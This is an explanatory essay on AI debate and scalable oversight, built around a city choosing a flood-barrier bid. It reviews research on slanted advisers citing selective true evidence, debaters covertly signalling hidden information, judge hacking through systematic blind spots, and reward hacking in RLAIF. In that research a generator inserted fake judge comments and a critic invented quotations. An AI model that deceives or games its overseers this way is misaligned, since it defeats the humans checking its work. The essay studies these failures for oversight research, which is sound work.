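Weighing the studies is also difficult because they may share a mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, who helped to invent debate, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. They consider AI systems that do safety research and help to assess whether the next generation of AI is safe. Many experiments may appear to support the same conclusion while sharing assumptions and methods, and the AI systems that ran them may share training data. The overall assessment can then be badly wrong even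 if no individual result is.

Suppose each of the ten engineering studies has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion about the bids. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 0.6%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same rainfall record, which has a 15% chance of being misleading, and that a misleading record would make every study wrong. If other errors bring each study's total chance of being wrong to 20%, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 15%.

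The theorems still hold when errors in the subclaims are correlated, because the definition of stability allows for this. The problem is the rule that the parties agree on before the debate for drawing the conclusion from the subclaims. If the rule is that A is better when most studies favour it, the debate can confirm that eight studies favour A, and the official can check any of them and find nothing wrong, while still relying on a single rainfall record.

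A good opponent could point out the shared record and propose a different rule. But someone would then have to make the difficult judgment of how much ten studies based on the same data are worth. Bowkis and colleagues raise this as an unsolved problem but do not prove that debate cannot handle it. The official could reduce the risk by asking both advisers, before they agree on a rule, to list the data and software the studies share.

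## True but one-sided evidence

Debate rules like these test the claims an adviser makes but may not reveal what it leaves out. Suppose four of the ten engineering studies favour bid A and six favour bid B. The adviser recommends A and cites only the four, quoting each accurately and giving the page. The official can check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

### What four studies out of ten prove

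How much this misleads her depends on what she believes about the studies she has not seen. Suppose each study identifies the better bid 70% of the time, the studies' errors are independent, and she starts at even odds. Each study favouring A then multiplies her odds on A by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and each study favouring B divides them by 7/3.

| What the official believes | Odds on A | Probability that A is better |
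|---|---|---|
| Only four studies exist | (7/3)⁴ | 97% |
| Ten exist, and the adviser picked four without regard to their results | (7/3)⁴ | 97% |
| Ten exist, and the adviser showed every one that favours A | (7/3)⁴⁻⁶ | 16% |

Knowing that ten studies exist does not help her unless she also asks why she has seen only these four. If she does, she can work out that the other six favour B and reach the same conclusion as someone who has read all ten.

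Having an AI check the advice may not solve the problem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested models from 14 families and found that a selection of individually true statements could lead them to a false conclusion, with success rates of up to 74.4%. Models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible than ordinary ones.

### Why withholding evidence can fail

Economists have argued since around 1980 that withholding evidence should not work at all. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) is one of the origins of this argument. It assumes that the adviser can prove what it says and cannot forge evidence, and that the decision-maker knows what evidence the adviser holds and which way the adviser is biased.

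Suppose the adviser has a certificate giving bid A's gates a score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. The adviser wants the official to think as highly of the gates as possible, and it can either show her the certificate or say nothing.

1. If the official read nothing into silence, she would guess the average score, 5.5. An adviser with a score of 6 or more would do better by showing the certificate.
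2. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so an adviser with a 4 or a 5 would show it too.
3. Silence would now mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an adviser with a 3 would show it.
4. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so an adviser with a 2 would show it.

Only an adviser with the lowest score gains nothing by showing the certificate, so the official can tell that a silent adviser has the lowest score. Economists call this *unravelling*. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) describe the same process, in which the people with the best information reveal it first, making it worthwhile for those with the next-best information to follow.

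The argument also covers vague statements, such as "the gates scored at least 4". The official can always assume the lowest score that fits what the adviser has proved. That score can never be higher than the real one, because a true statement has to fit the real score, so the adviser gains nothing by being vague. Under the same rule, she would count every one of the ten studies she has not seen as favouring B.

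Milgrom and Roberts conclude in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a decision-maker may not need competing advisers if she can reason this way and knows enough about the subject and the adviser's interests. If she cannot reason this way or does not know enough, competition does not generally guarantee that she learns everything relevant, although it can when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

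### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling stops if the official does not know whether the evidence exists, a case that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone tested the gates. An adviser with a bad certificate can now pass for one with no certificate. In 20 equally likely cases, ten have no certificate, and the official's best guess for those gates is 5.5. If the adviser hides scores from 1 to 4, another four cases have a hidden certificate, with an average score of 2.5. Her best estimate after silence is therefore

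(10 × 5.5 + 4 × 2.5) / 14 ≈ 4.6

The process stops here because an adviser with a score of 4 gains by hiding it and one with a score of 5 gains by showing it. The official is right on average, but she treats gates that scored 1 the same as gates that nobody tested. The same problem arises with the studies if the adviser cites four and she has no list of the rest, because she cannot tell whether to count six missing studies against A or none.

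She also needs to know which way the adviser leans, which in her case is secret. She could instead assume that whatever the adviser left out contradicts its recommendation. That would work against a lean in either direction, but if an honest adviser cited only four of eight favourable studies to keep its answer short, she would wrongly count the other four against its recommendation. Any limit on length also lets a slanted adviser give brevity as its reason for leaving studies out.

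People may also be too trusting to reason in this way. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player held a number and could either show it to the other or keep quiet. Players tended to show favourable numbers and withhold unfavourable ones, and the people guessing the numbers were not suspicious enough of silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* proposes that gaps may be easier to interpret when people can see what was disclosed. For example, if a company reports on one part of its business but not another, investors may more easily infer that the missing news is bad. A city could apply this by giving the adviser a form with a row for every study, so that an omission leaves a visible blank.

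### When the adviser cannot prove its claims

Some advice consists of judgments that the adviser cannot back with documents. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses this case. In its model, the larger the adviser's bias, the less it can credibly communicate.

For example, suppose the best height for the barrier is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5 metres. The adviser knows the best height but always wants the barrier 10 centimetres higher. If the official believed its exact figures, it would add 10 centimetres to each one, so she can't trust them. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the best height is below or above 4.3 metres. She would then build to 4.15 metres if it said below and 4.65 if it said above. An adviser that knows the best height is exactly 4.3 wants 4.4, which is midway between those two heights, so it has no reason to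 misreport. If it wanted the barrier at least 25 centimetres higher than the best height, she could learn nothing about the best height from what it said.

With a certificate, by contrast, the official could learn the truth even from an adviser with a very strong bias. This is a good reason to ask for documents instead of opinions. Many real claims fall between these two. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models disputes in which each party can misrepresent the evidence, but only at a cost.

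### Two advisers with opposed interests

If the official brings in a second adviser that wants bid B to win, that adviser will show her the six studies the first left out. She does not need to know how many studies exist or infer anything from what an adviser leaves out. If she holds a mistaken belief about the bids, the mistake hurts one of the two advisers, which can correct it by showing her the evidence.

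This works only if the adviser whose case is hurt by the omission has the evidence. In the story experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges often chose the wrong answer because the honest debater failed to use an important passage. The advisers' interests must also conflict over the evidence. If an eleventh study found that the city needs no barrier, both advisers would want to hide it, since neither bid would win.

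When disclosure is costly, adding advisers can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each adviser may disclose less if it expects the others to disclose more (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*).

Opposed advisers can also be useful when neither produces evidence. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their cases, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates. He found the adversarial procedure better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. He attributes this to the arbitrator's ability to place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence, which means ruling against that party if neither side produces any.

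As a simplified example, suppose the adviser for A would find decisive evidence 80% of the time if A were better, the adviser for B would find it 40% of the time if B were better, and each would hide anything that favoured the other side. If both are silent, the probability that A is better is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, so the official should choose B. She would be right 90% of the time overall. If she investigated by herself and found the decisive evidence 60% of the time, the average of the two advisers' rates, she would have to guess in the remaining cases and would be right only 80% of the time. In this example, her advantage depends on knowing which adviser is better informed. If both had a 60% chance of finding evidence, she would learn nothing from their silence and would be right 80% of the time either way.

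Dewatripont and Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), give a different reason for using opposed parties, namely that they may search harder. When a single investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the decision often stays the same, just as if she had found nothing, so a client who pays according to the decision cannot reward her for the extra work. If two advocates are each paid when their own side wins, both have a reason to search.

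A decision-maker who hears only the most favourable evidence from each side may get a distorted picture. Suppose nine estimates of a barrier's cost average $40 million, the lowest of them is $38 million, and a tenth estimate is $60 million. If one adviser shows the lowest and the other the highest, splitting the difference gives $49 million, while the average of all ten is $42 million. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled the trade-off between the parties' better information and a neutral investigator's fairer sample, and found that neither relying on the parties nor relying on the investigator was always better.

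### What happens in human disputes

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, staged laboratory disputes over money in which one party knew a hidden fact that would hurt its case. Under the adversarial procedure the parties questioned each other, and under the inquisitorial one the decision-maker asked the questions. The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing the fact when the other party knew nothing about it, but the adversarial procedure was better when the other party had a clue about it.

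This suggests that an opponent helps most when it knows enough to ask the right question. An AI opponent could do that if it had seen all ten studies, but not if it had seen only the first adviser's four. The experiment involved people arguing over small stakes, so it supports the general point better than it supports any prediction about AI advisers.

The experiments also cast doubt on Shin's account of silence. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, Block and Parker (2000) examined the disputes in which the decisive fact never came out and found that decision-makers did not draw the inferences Shin's theory predicts. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the money equally, which would be little help to an official who has to choose one bid.

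Questioning can also discredit honest evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a court case in which the parties cannot lie but can withhold evidence. There is always one document, which is right 70% of the time, and sometimes a second, which settles the case. The court does not know whether the second exists. If the plaintiff shows only the first, the defendant's lawyer can ask questions designed to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding another. The plaintiff's lawyer may then have a right of reply, called *redirect examination*.

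The table gives one of their numerical examples. A court that saw all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Plaintiff who withheld fails questioning | Court decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and reply | 84% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

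The cross-examiner wants the plaintiff to fail, so it makes its questions as harsh as it can while a failure would still persuade the court to rule against the plaintiff. Many honest plaintiffs fail as a result. Harsh questioning makes the court less accurate because both sides put less effort into finding evidence. The extra failures alone would not reduce accuracy, because fewer wrongful wins for the plaintiff would balance the extra wrongful losses. A right of reply saves most of the honest plaintiffs from losing, but it also saves some who withheld evidence.

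With a different set of possible questions, accuracy fell to 71.7% under cross-examination alone and recovered only to 76.0% with a reply, slightly below the accuracy without questioning. Advisers that hold the whole record have less to search for, so the official might lose less accuracy from cross-examination than the court does. She should still let an adviser answer before she concludes that it hid something.

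### What an honest debate can still convey

Even if two opposed advisers lead the official to the right verdict, they may influence what she believes about other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe with evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked the judge to decide the cause. Similarly, the adviser for B could win honestly with evidence that also makes A's builder look careless, and the official might remember this when the builder bids for another contract.

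Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's *task objective*, such as winning, from a *latent objective*, which is some other effect of the exchange. If Φ measures success at the task and Ψ measures the other effect, the debater maximises the expected value of

Φ + *λ* × Ψ

where *λ* is the weight it gives to the latent objective. It considers only strategies whose expected task success stays above an acceptable level. It need not lie, break a rule or bring about a wrong verdict, because a task often has many successful strategies and the debater can choose among them.

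In their simplest example, which involves no debate, a machine must find a marked entry in a list with two halves. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but one half contains three times as many as the other. If the machine searches at random, its answer will come from the fuller half 75% of the time, so the answer gives the reader a hint about which half is fuller. A machine that chooses where to look can make the hint stronger without ever giving a wrong answer.

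The main results concern the version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater estimates a probability at each step, such as the share of human raters who would find a flaw in a study. A debater with a latent objective adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if some hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. The opponent makes its own estimates and challenges any of the debater's that differ from its own by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the steps.

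If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the honest calculation would give a "yes". Meanwhile, the information that the judge's view of the debate contains about the hidden hypothesis is at least proportional to

*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*)

where *T* is the number of steps and *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hypothesis, measured in bits. (The paper's discussion has Δ in place of Δ², but the proof gives Δ².) The effect is like that of a very slightly weighted coin, which looks fair after ten tosses but not after ten million. Larger values of Δ carry more information per step but make a successful challenge more likely.

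For *K* = 1, the debater can shift each estimate by up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on its chance of winning. With shifts of that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after almost six million steps of debate. The formula is a lower limit, so more information could leak sooner, but it gives little reason to worry about a three-round debate over two bids. A challenge can reveal more, because the judge then sees the disputed estimate. In the model, anyone who knows how the debater altered that estimate can usually fully identify the hypothesis from it.

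The theorem concerns how much someone could learn about the hypothesis from the debate, whether or not the judge notices. It does not show that a debater can make her believe something false. Holland and colleagues mention a measure of distorted beliefs but do not analyse it, and they did not test language models. Their mathematics therefore supports the bridge example only indirectly. It shows that a debater can still communicate something else when the verdicts are correct and the steps are accurate, but not how far a selection of true evidence would sway a person.

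The remedy is to let the opponent challenge a persistent bias over the last *W* steps as well as an error in a single step. Honest estimation errors partly cancel out over many steps, while a constant bias adds up. If Δ is at least 1/(*d*√*W*), the biased debater wins at most 1 in 150 debates, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 3 in 5.

To catch biases as small as 1/(16*d*), the opponent needs a window of at least 256 steps, and the judge has to check all of them. With the paper's constants and *K* = 1, this takes about 11 billion human judgments if every step depends on a human judgment, compared with about 20 million for an ordinary challenge. Smaller constants would reduce both figures, but the number of judgments would still grow with the window.

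The remedy also targets only the strategy in the theorem. A debater could raise its estimates on odd steps and lower them on even ones to signal that the hypothesis is true, and do the reverse to signal that it is false. The deviations would cancel out over the window, but a reader who knew the pattern could still decode them. Holland and colleagues accept that their check does not make a transcript confidential, and suggest exploring limits on the transcript's length, precision and readership.

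### Rules that deal with omission

A city can deal with the six missing studies more simply. It can start by having someone other than the adviser list all the evidence before the adviser writes anything, and by giving the official and both advisers access to the full record. The official can then see that the adviser cited four of the ten studies and ask about the rest. She can notice the gap without understanding the hydraulic models, although she may need help to judge whether an omitted study matters.

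A right of reply gives that work to the opposing adviser. The city should let each adviser see the other's case, name any evidence the other left out, and answer any accusation of withholding evidence. If the official consults only one adviser, they could get part of the benefit by giving the advice and the full record to a second AI from a different developer and telling it to argue for the other bid.

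Neither rule reveals evidence that is missing from the record or that both advisers want to hide. For that, the city needs a separate search by someone with no stake in either bid. The results can also help the official estimate how much is still missing, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the adviser cited four studies, and an independent searcher finds five, two of which are among the four. If the searcher's five are a fair sample of all the studies, the adviser cited about two-fifths of them, so the total is about

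4 / (2/5) = 10

The two lists together contain seven studies, so about three more probably exist. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it will be too low if the searcher tends to find the same well-known studies that the adviser cited. If all three studies that the searcher found and the adviser left out favour B, the official has reason to suspect slant and to keep searching before she signs.

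## AI judges, judge errors and training by debate

The official has one contract to award, so she can judge a debate about it herself. A city that wanted a debate over every purchase would not have enough officials to judge them all, and a developer that trains an adviser by debate may need a verdict on every practice answer. Both could use an AI model as the judge. The most capable model is a poor choice, because it is often the one being checked for slant. A weaker model that people have tested for longer, such as the previous version of the same adviser, may be easier to trust. If debate lets the weaker model judge a stronger one reliably, the stronger model could later judge its own successor.

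### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this in 2024, with models that are now well out of date. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies with an assigned answer. Debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no significant advantage over asking the judge directly, according to the summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

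The researchers also read 24 debates that their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about popular misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited the wrong answer.

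In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help an AI judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic running on the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so there was no information gap between it and the debaters. For comparison, the proposer also argued alone, as in open consultancy.

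The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Strong model and judge | Problems | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
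|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

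With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic's own verdicts were more accurate than the judge's unaided verdicts. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, so it could add little. Those judges also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. In all five pairs, the debater was stronger than the judge and better at checking solutions than at finding them, so these conditions were not enough to produce a gain.

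Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that gained, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same improvement on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come merely from giving the judge more to read. In the pairs that gained, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to produce more wrong answers like it.

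Elasky and colleagues treat their condition as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs and they found it in the same data that supports it. A more capable critic and a judge that checks always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The critics were not trained to win and were free to agree. The judges that benefited scored within about three points of the critic, so a city could have done nearly as well by following the critic. A separate judge is worth having when the critic may be slanted, which this experiment did not test.

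### Judges that follow the better advocate

Unlike programming problems, many disputes that a city might give to an AI judge have no right answer, and the judge may then side with whoever argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases on which the human judges had disagreed, taking this as a sign that a competent lawyer could defend either side.

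Four AI models of varying skill wrote 1,200 arguments between them. In each trial, the researchers drew one argument for each side, written by different models, and gave the pair to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different settings. Each writer appeared at random on either side of each case, so a judge that decided purely on the law and the facts would pick each writer about half the time.

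All 20 judges favoured the stronger advocates. Averaged over the possible pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

A stronger advocate may deserve to win more often if it raises good points that the other side misses. Suttle and Lillis therefore had the advocates write some of their arguments after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The stronger advocates kept most of their advantage, which suggests that they were not winning mainly by raising points that the weaker ones missed.

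Judges that are hard to persuade are not always good judges. A judge that chose at random would score as perfectly unpersuadable on this measure, and further tests suggested that some of the less persuadable models were bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle warns that a persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. If each builder sent its own AI adviser to argue before an AI judge, the contract could go to the builder with the better adviser. The city could reduce this risk by supplying both advisers.

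### Mistakes that AI judges share

A second AI judge can catch the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without written reasoning. The judges rated texts such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria. The researchers compared 5,003 of these ratings with human ones.

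The language models repeated most of the errors that the two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, had each made most confidently. If the judges' errors had been independent, the language models would have given the same wrong verdict about half the time. They gave it 96.0% of the time on Jev's errors and 86.5% on Decider's. Higher-priced models from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors. Pooling the verdicts in a jury was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

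Some of these "errors" may not have been errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and in 62 of them those people disagreed about the rating. The human raters had also followed instructions that the AI judges did not see. Whatever the cause, agreement among AI judges added much less evidence than one would expect from the number of judges.

### How one blind spot can decide a long debate

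When a judge errs at random, the honest debater loses some debates it should have won, but repeating the debate can correct for this. If the judge's errors are systematic, a dishonest debater can learn to exploit them. Winning this way instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

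The halving game for the cost estimate shows how a small blind spot can overturn a large conclusion. Suppose the judge always mistakes a price per unit for the price of the whole order. A supplier quotes $400,000 for each of four gates, so the right entry is $1.6 million:

1. The adviser for bid A enters $400,000, which makes the total $1.2 million too low. It splits the list in half as usual and states totals that add up.
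2. The opponent knows where the error is and follows it correctly through all ten rounds to the gates.
3. The judge compares the entry of $400,000 with the quotation of $400,000, sees a match and rules for the adviser.

The judge therefore accepts the false total, although the opponent made no mistake. The same blind spot can also hurt an honest adviser. If the adviser had entered $1.6 million, a dishonest opponent could have led the debate to the same item, and the judge would have rejected a correct total. Repeating either debate would produce the same verdict.

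The debaters' power to choose the last question makes the judge's average accuracy misleading. Suppose the judge is right about 99% of such questions and always wrong about the rest. If the argument contains 100 possible last questions, and each independently has a 1% chance of falling in the blind spot, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A dishonest debater can win if it can find a question the judge gets wrong and steer the debate to it, even if the judge errs on only one in a hundred randomly chosen questions.

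In training, the error spreads to other estimates. When an adviser that enters $400,000 beats one that enters the correct $1.6 million, the developer's algorithm adjusts the model towards the winner. The trained adviser will then tend to understate unit-priced items in every estimate and favour bids that contain more of them, even though no owner wanted this.

A jury helps if its members have different blind spots. If three jurors each independently misjudge a random 1% of questions, the chance that a majority misjudges at least one of the 100 is about 3%, compared with 63% for a single juror. But if the three share half of their blind spots, the chance is still at least 39%. The shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found suggest that three AI models would be closer to the second case. Carro and colleagues found that expanding AI panels from three judges to seven did not significantly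 improve accuracy. The city might gain more by adding a quantity surveyor, who would not confuse the two prices, than by adding four more models.

### What debate rewards in training

Training lets a model learn judge hacking by practice. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of an adviser's right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, and the adviser is rewarded when the judge accepts its answer. The adviser's average reward is then *a* − *b* higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If *b* rises to equal *a*, the adviser gets no more reward for being right than for being wrong, however many answers the judge accepts.

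In 2025, Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the *agent score difference*, which compares an adviser's score for telling the truth with its score for deceiving the judge. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, being right rather than wrong raised an adviser's chance of acceptance by 21 percentage points in a consultancy (84% against 63%) and by 40 points in a debate (70% against 30%). By this measure, debate gave advisers almost twice the incentive to be right.

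*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Developers like it because it works on tasks without an answer key, but training gradually reinforces answers that the judge wrongly accepts. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning rewards through flaws in the reward signal instead of by doing the task well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a critic would slow reward hacking.

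They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Each practice debate went as follows:

1. The generator wrote a solution that ended in a final answer.
2. The critic, which was the same model with a different prompt, wrote a short critique of it.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.
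4. The generator received a reward *r*, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − *r*. If six of the eight accepted the answer, the generator got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusted the model in both roles. The judge stayed *frozen*, meaning that nothing in the training changed it.

The generator and the critic could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, since a developer who had an answer key would not need a judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

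### Whether the judge stayed reliable

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *TP* right answers and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong answers and *FN* right ones, the coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

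Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its verdicts are still correct 77% of the time, but the coefficient drops to 0.24. Being right used to raise the generator's chance of acceptance by 53 percentage points, and now raises it by only 11.

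Without a critic, the generator's reward similarly kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the generator's steps.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The generator did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The table shows the generator's highest accuracy on test problems.

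| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gain is small, at about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, after the peak, accuracy fell without a critic and held steady with one. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so cannot know when to stop training.

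Some of the delay in hacking may have come from slower learning in general. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers made each adjustment in the debate runs a quarter of the usual size, and only half of the practice went into writing solutions. Slower learning would not easily explain the higher peak, but it makes the critic's contribution to the judge's lasting reliability harder to estimate.

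The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique helped, and letting the generator reply to it raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals rarely change a verdict. A longer exchange seems to help when the judge cannot work out the answer on its own.

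In another test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. Early in training it obeyed, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end it ignored the instruction and solved the problems as well as before, with or without a critic. This result is encouraging for cases where an owner adds slant through a prompt, but the test is mild. Slant absorbed in earlier training may be harder to remove than an instruction that conflicts with the model's reward.

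### When the critic hacks the judge

These results depended on limiting each critique to 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. However, a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain.

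Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed the generator had misread the question. The city could stop the invented quotations with software that checks them against the documents, as some debate experiments did.

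Kenton and colleagues also trained critics on the correct answers to find out what was limiting them. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so well, while one that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. The difficulty therefore lay largely in persuading the judge.

In 2026, Wells and colleagues reported a less favourable result from a similar experiment. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to Wells and colleagues' problems, which were so easy that the model had almost mastered them before training. Wells and colleagues then limited how long the model could reason, which Kenton and colleagues consider artificial. This explanation comes from the team with the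 better result, and nobody has yet tested it by changing one factor at a time. In both experiments, critics learned to win with bad arguments when they could, but the generator still became more accurate.

In an earlier experiment, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to debate against itself made the judge more accurate. The debates were about stories the judge could not see, and each side defended an assigned answer. Training increased the judge's accuracy by about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. These debaters held information that the judge needed, whereas the mathematics judge could see the whole problem. We can therefore infer little from the gain about whether training helps when the judge has the evidence but cannot follow it.

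### Overseeing systems that are much stronger

In all of these experiments, the judge was weaker than the debaters but not hopelessly so. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap grows. They used four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code, in which an overseer tries to catch or outargue a stronger system, and they rated the players on the Elo scale. They reported that overseers succeeded most often in debate for a given gap, but that their success rate fell in every game as the other system grew stronger.

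One response is to keep each capability gap small by having each model oversee only a slightly stronger successor. But errors can accumulate. If each of four steps had an independent 90% chance of success, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. The model judging the second step would also have any slant that the first step missed.

### Mediation instead of debate

A very weak judge may gain nothing from a debate it cannot follow. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore had the advisers try to settle their differences before the judge decided. In each turn, the advisers identified the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differed, and then each either kept its own answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns.

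The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. If *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a dispute, the judge's accuracy under mediation is roughly

P(both advisers end up right) + *q* × P(they still disagree)

In a debate neither adviser may change its answer, so the second probability is 1 and accuracy equals *q*. For a judge that understands nothing, *q* is one half. Averaged over all the tests, judges scored 49.2% after debates, 62.1% after mediation, and 57.0% after reading the two advisers' separate cases with no exchange between them. On their own, these judges scored about 20%, because the questions had more than two possible answers.

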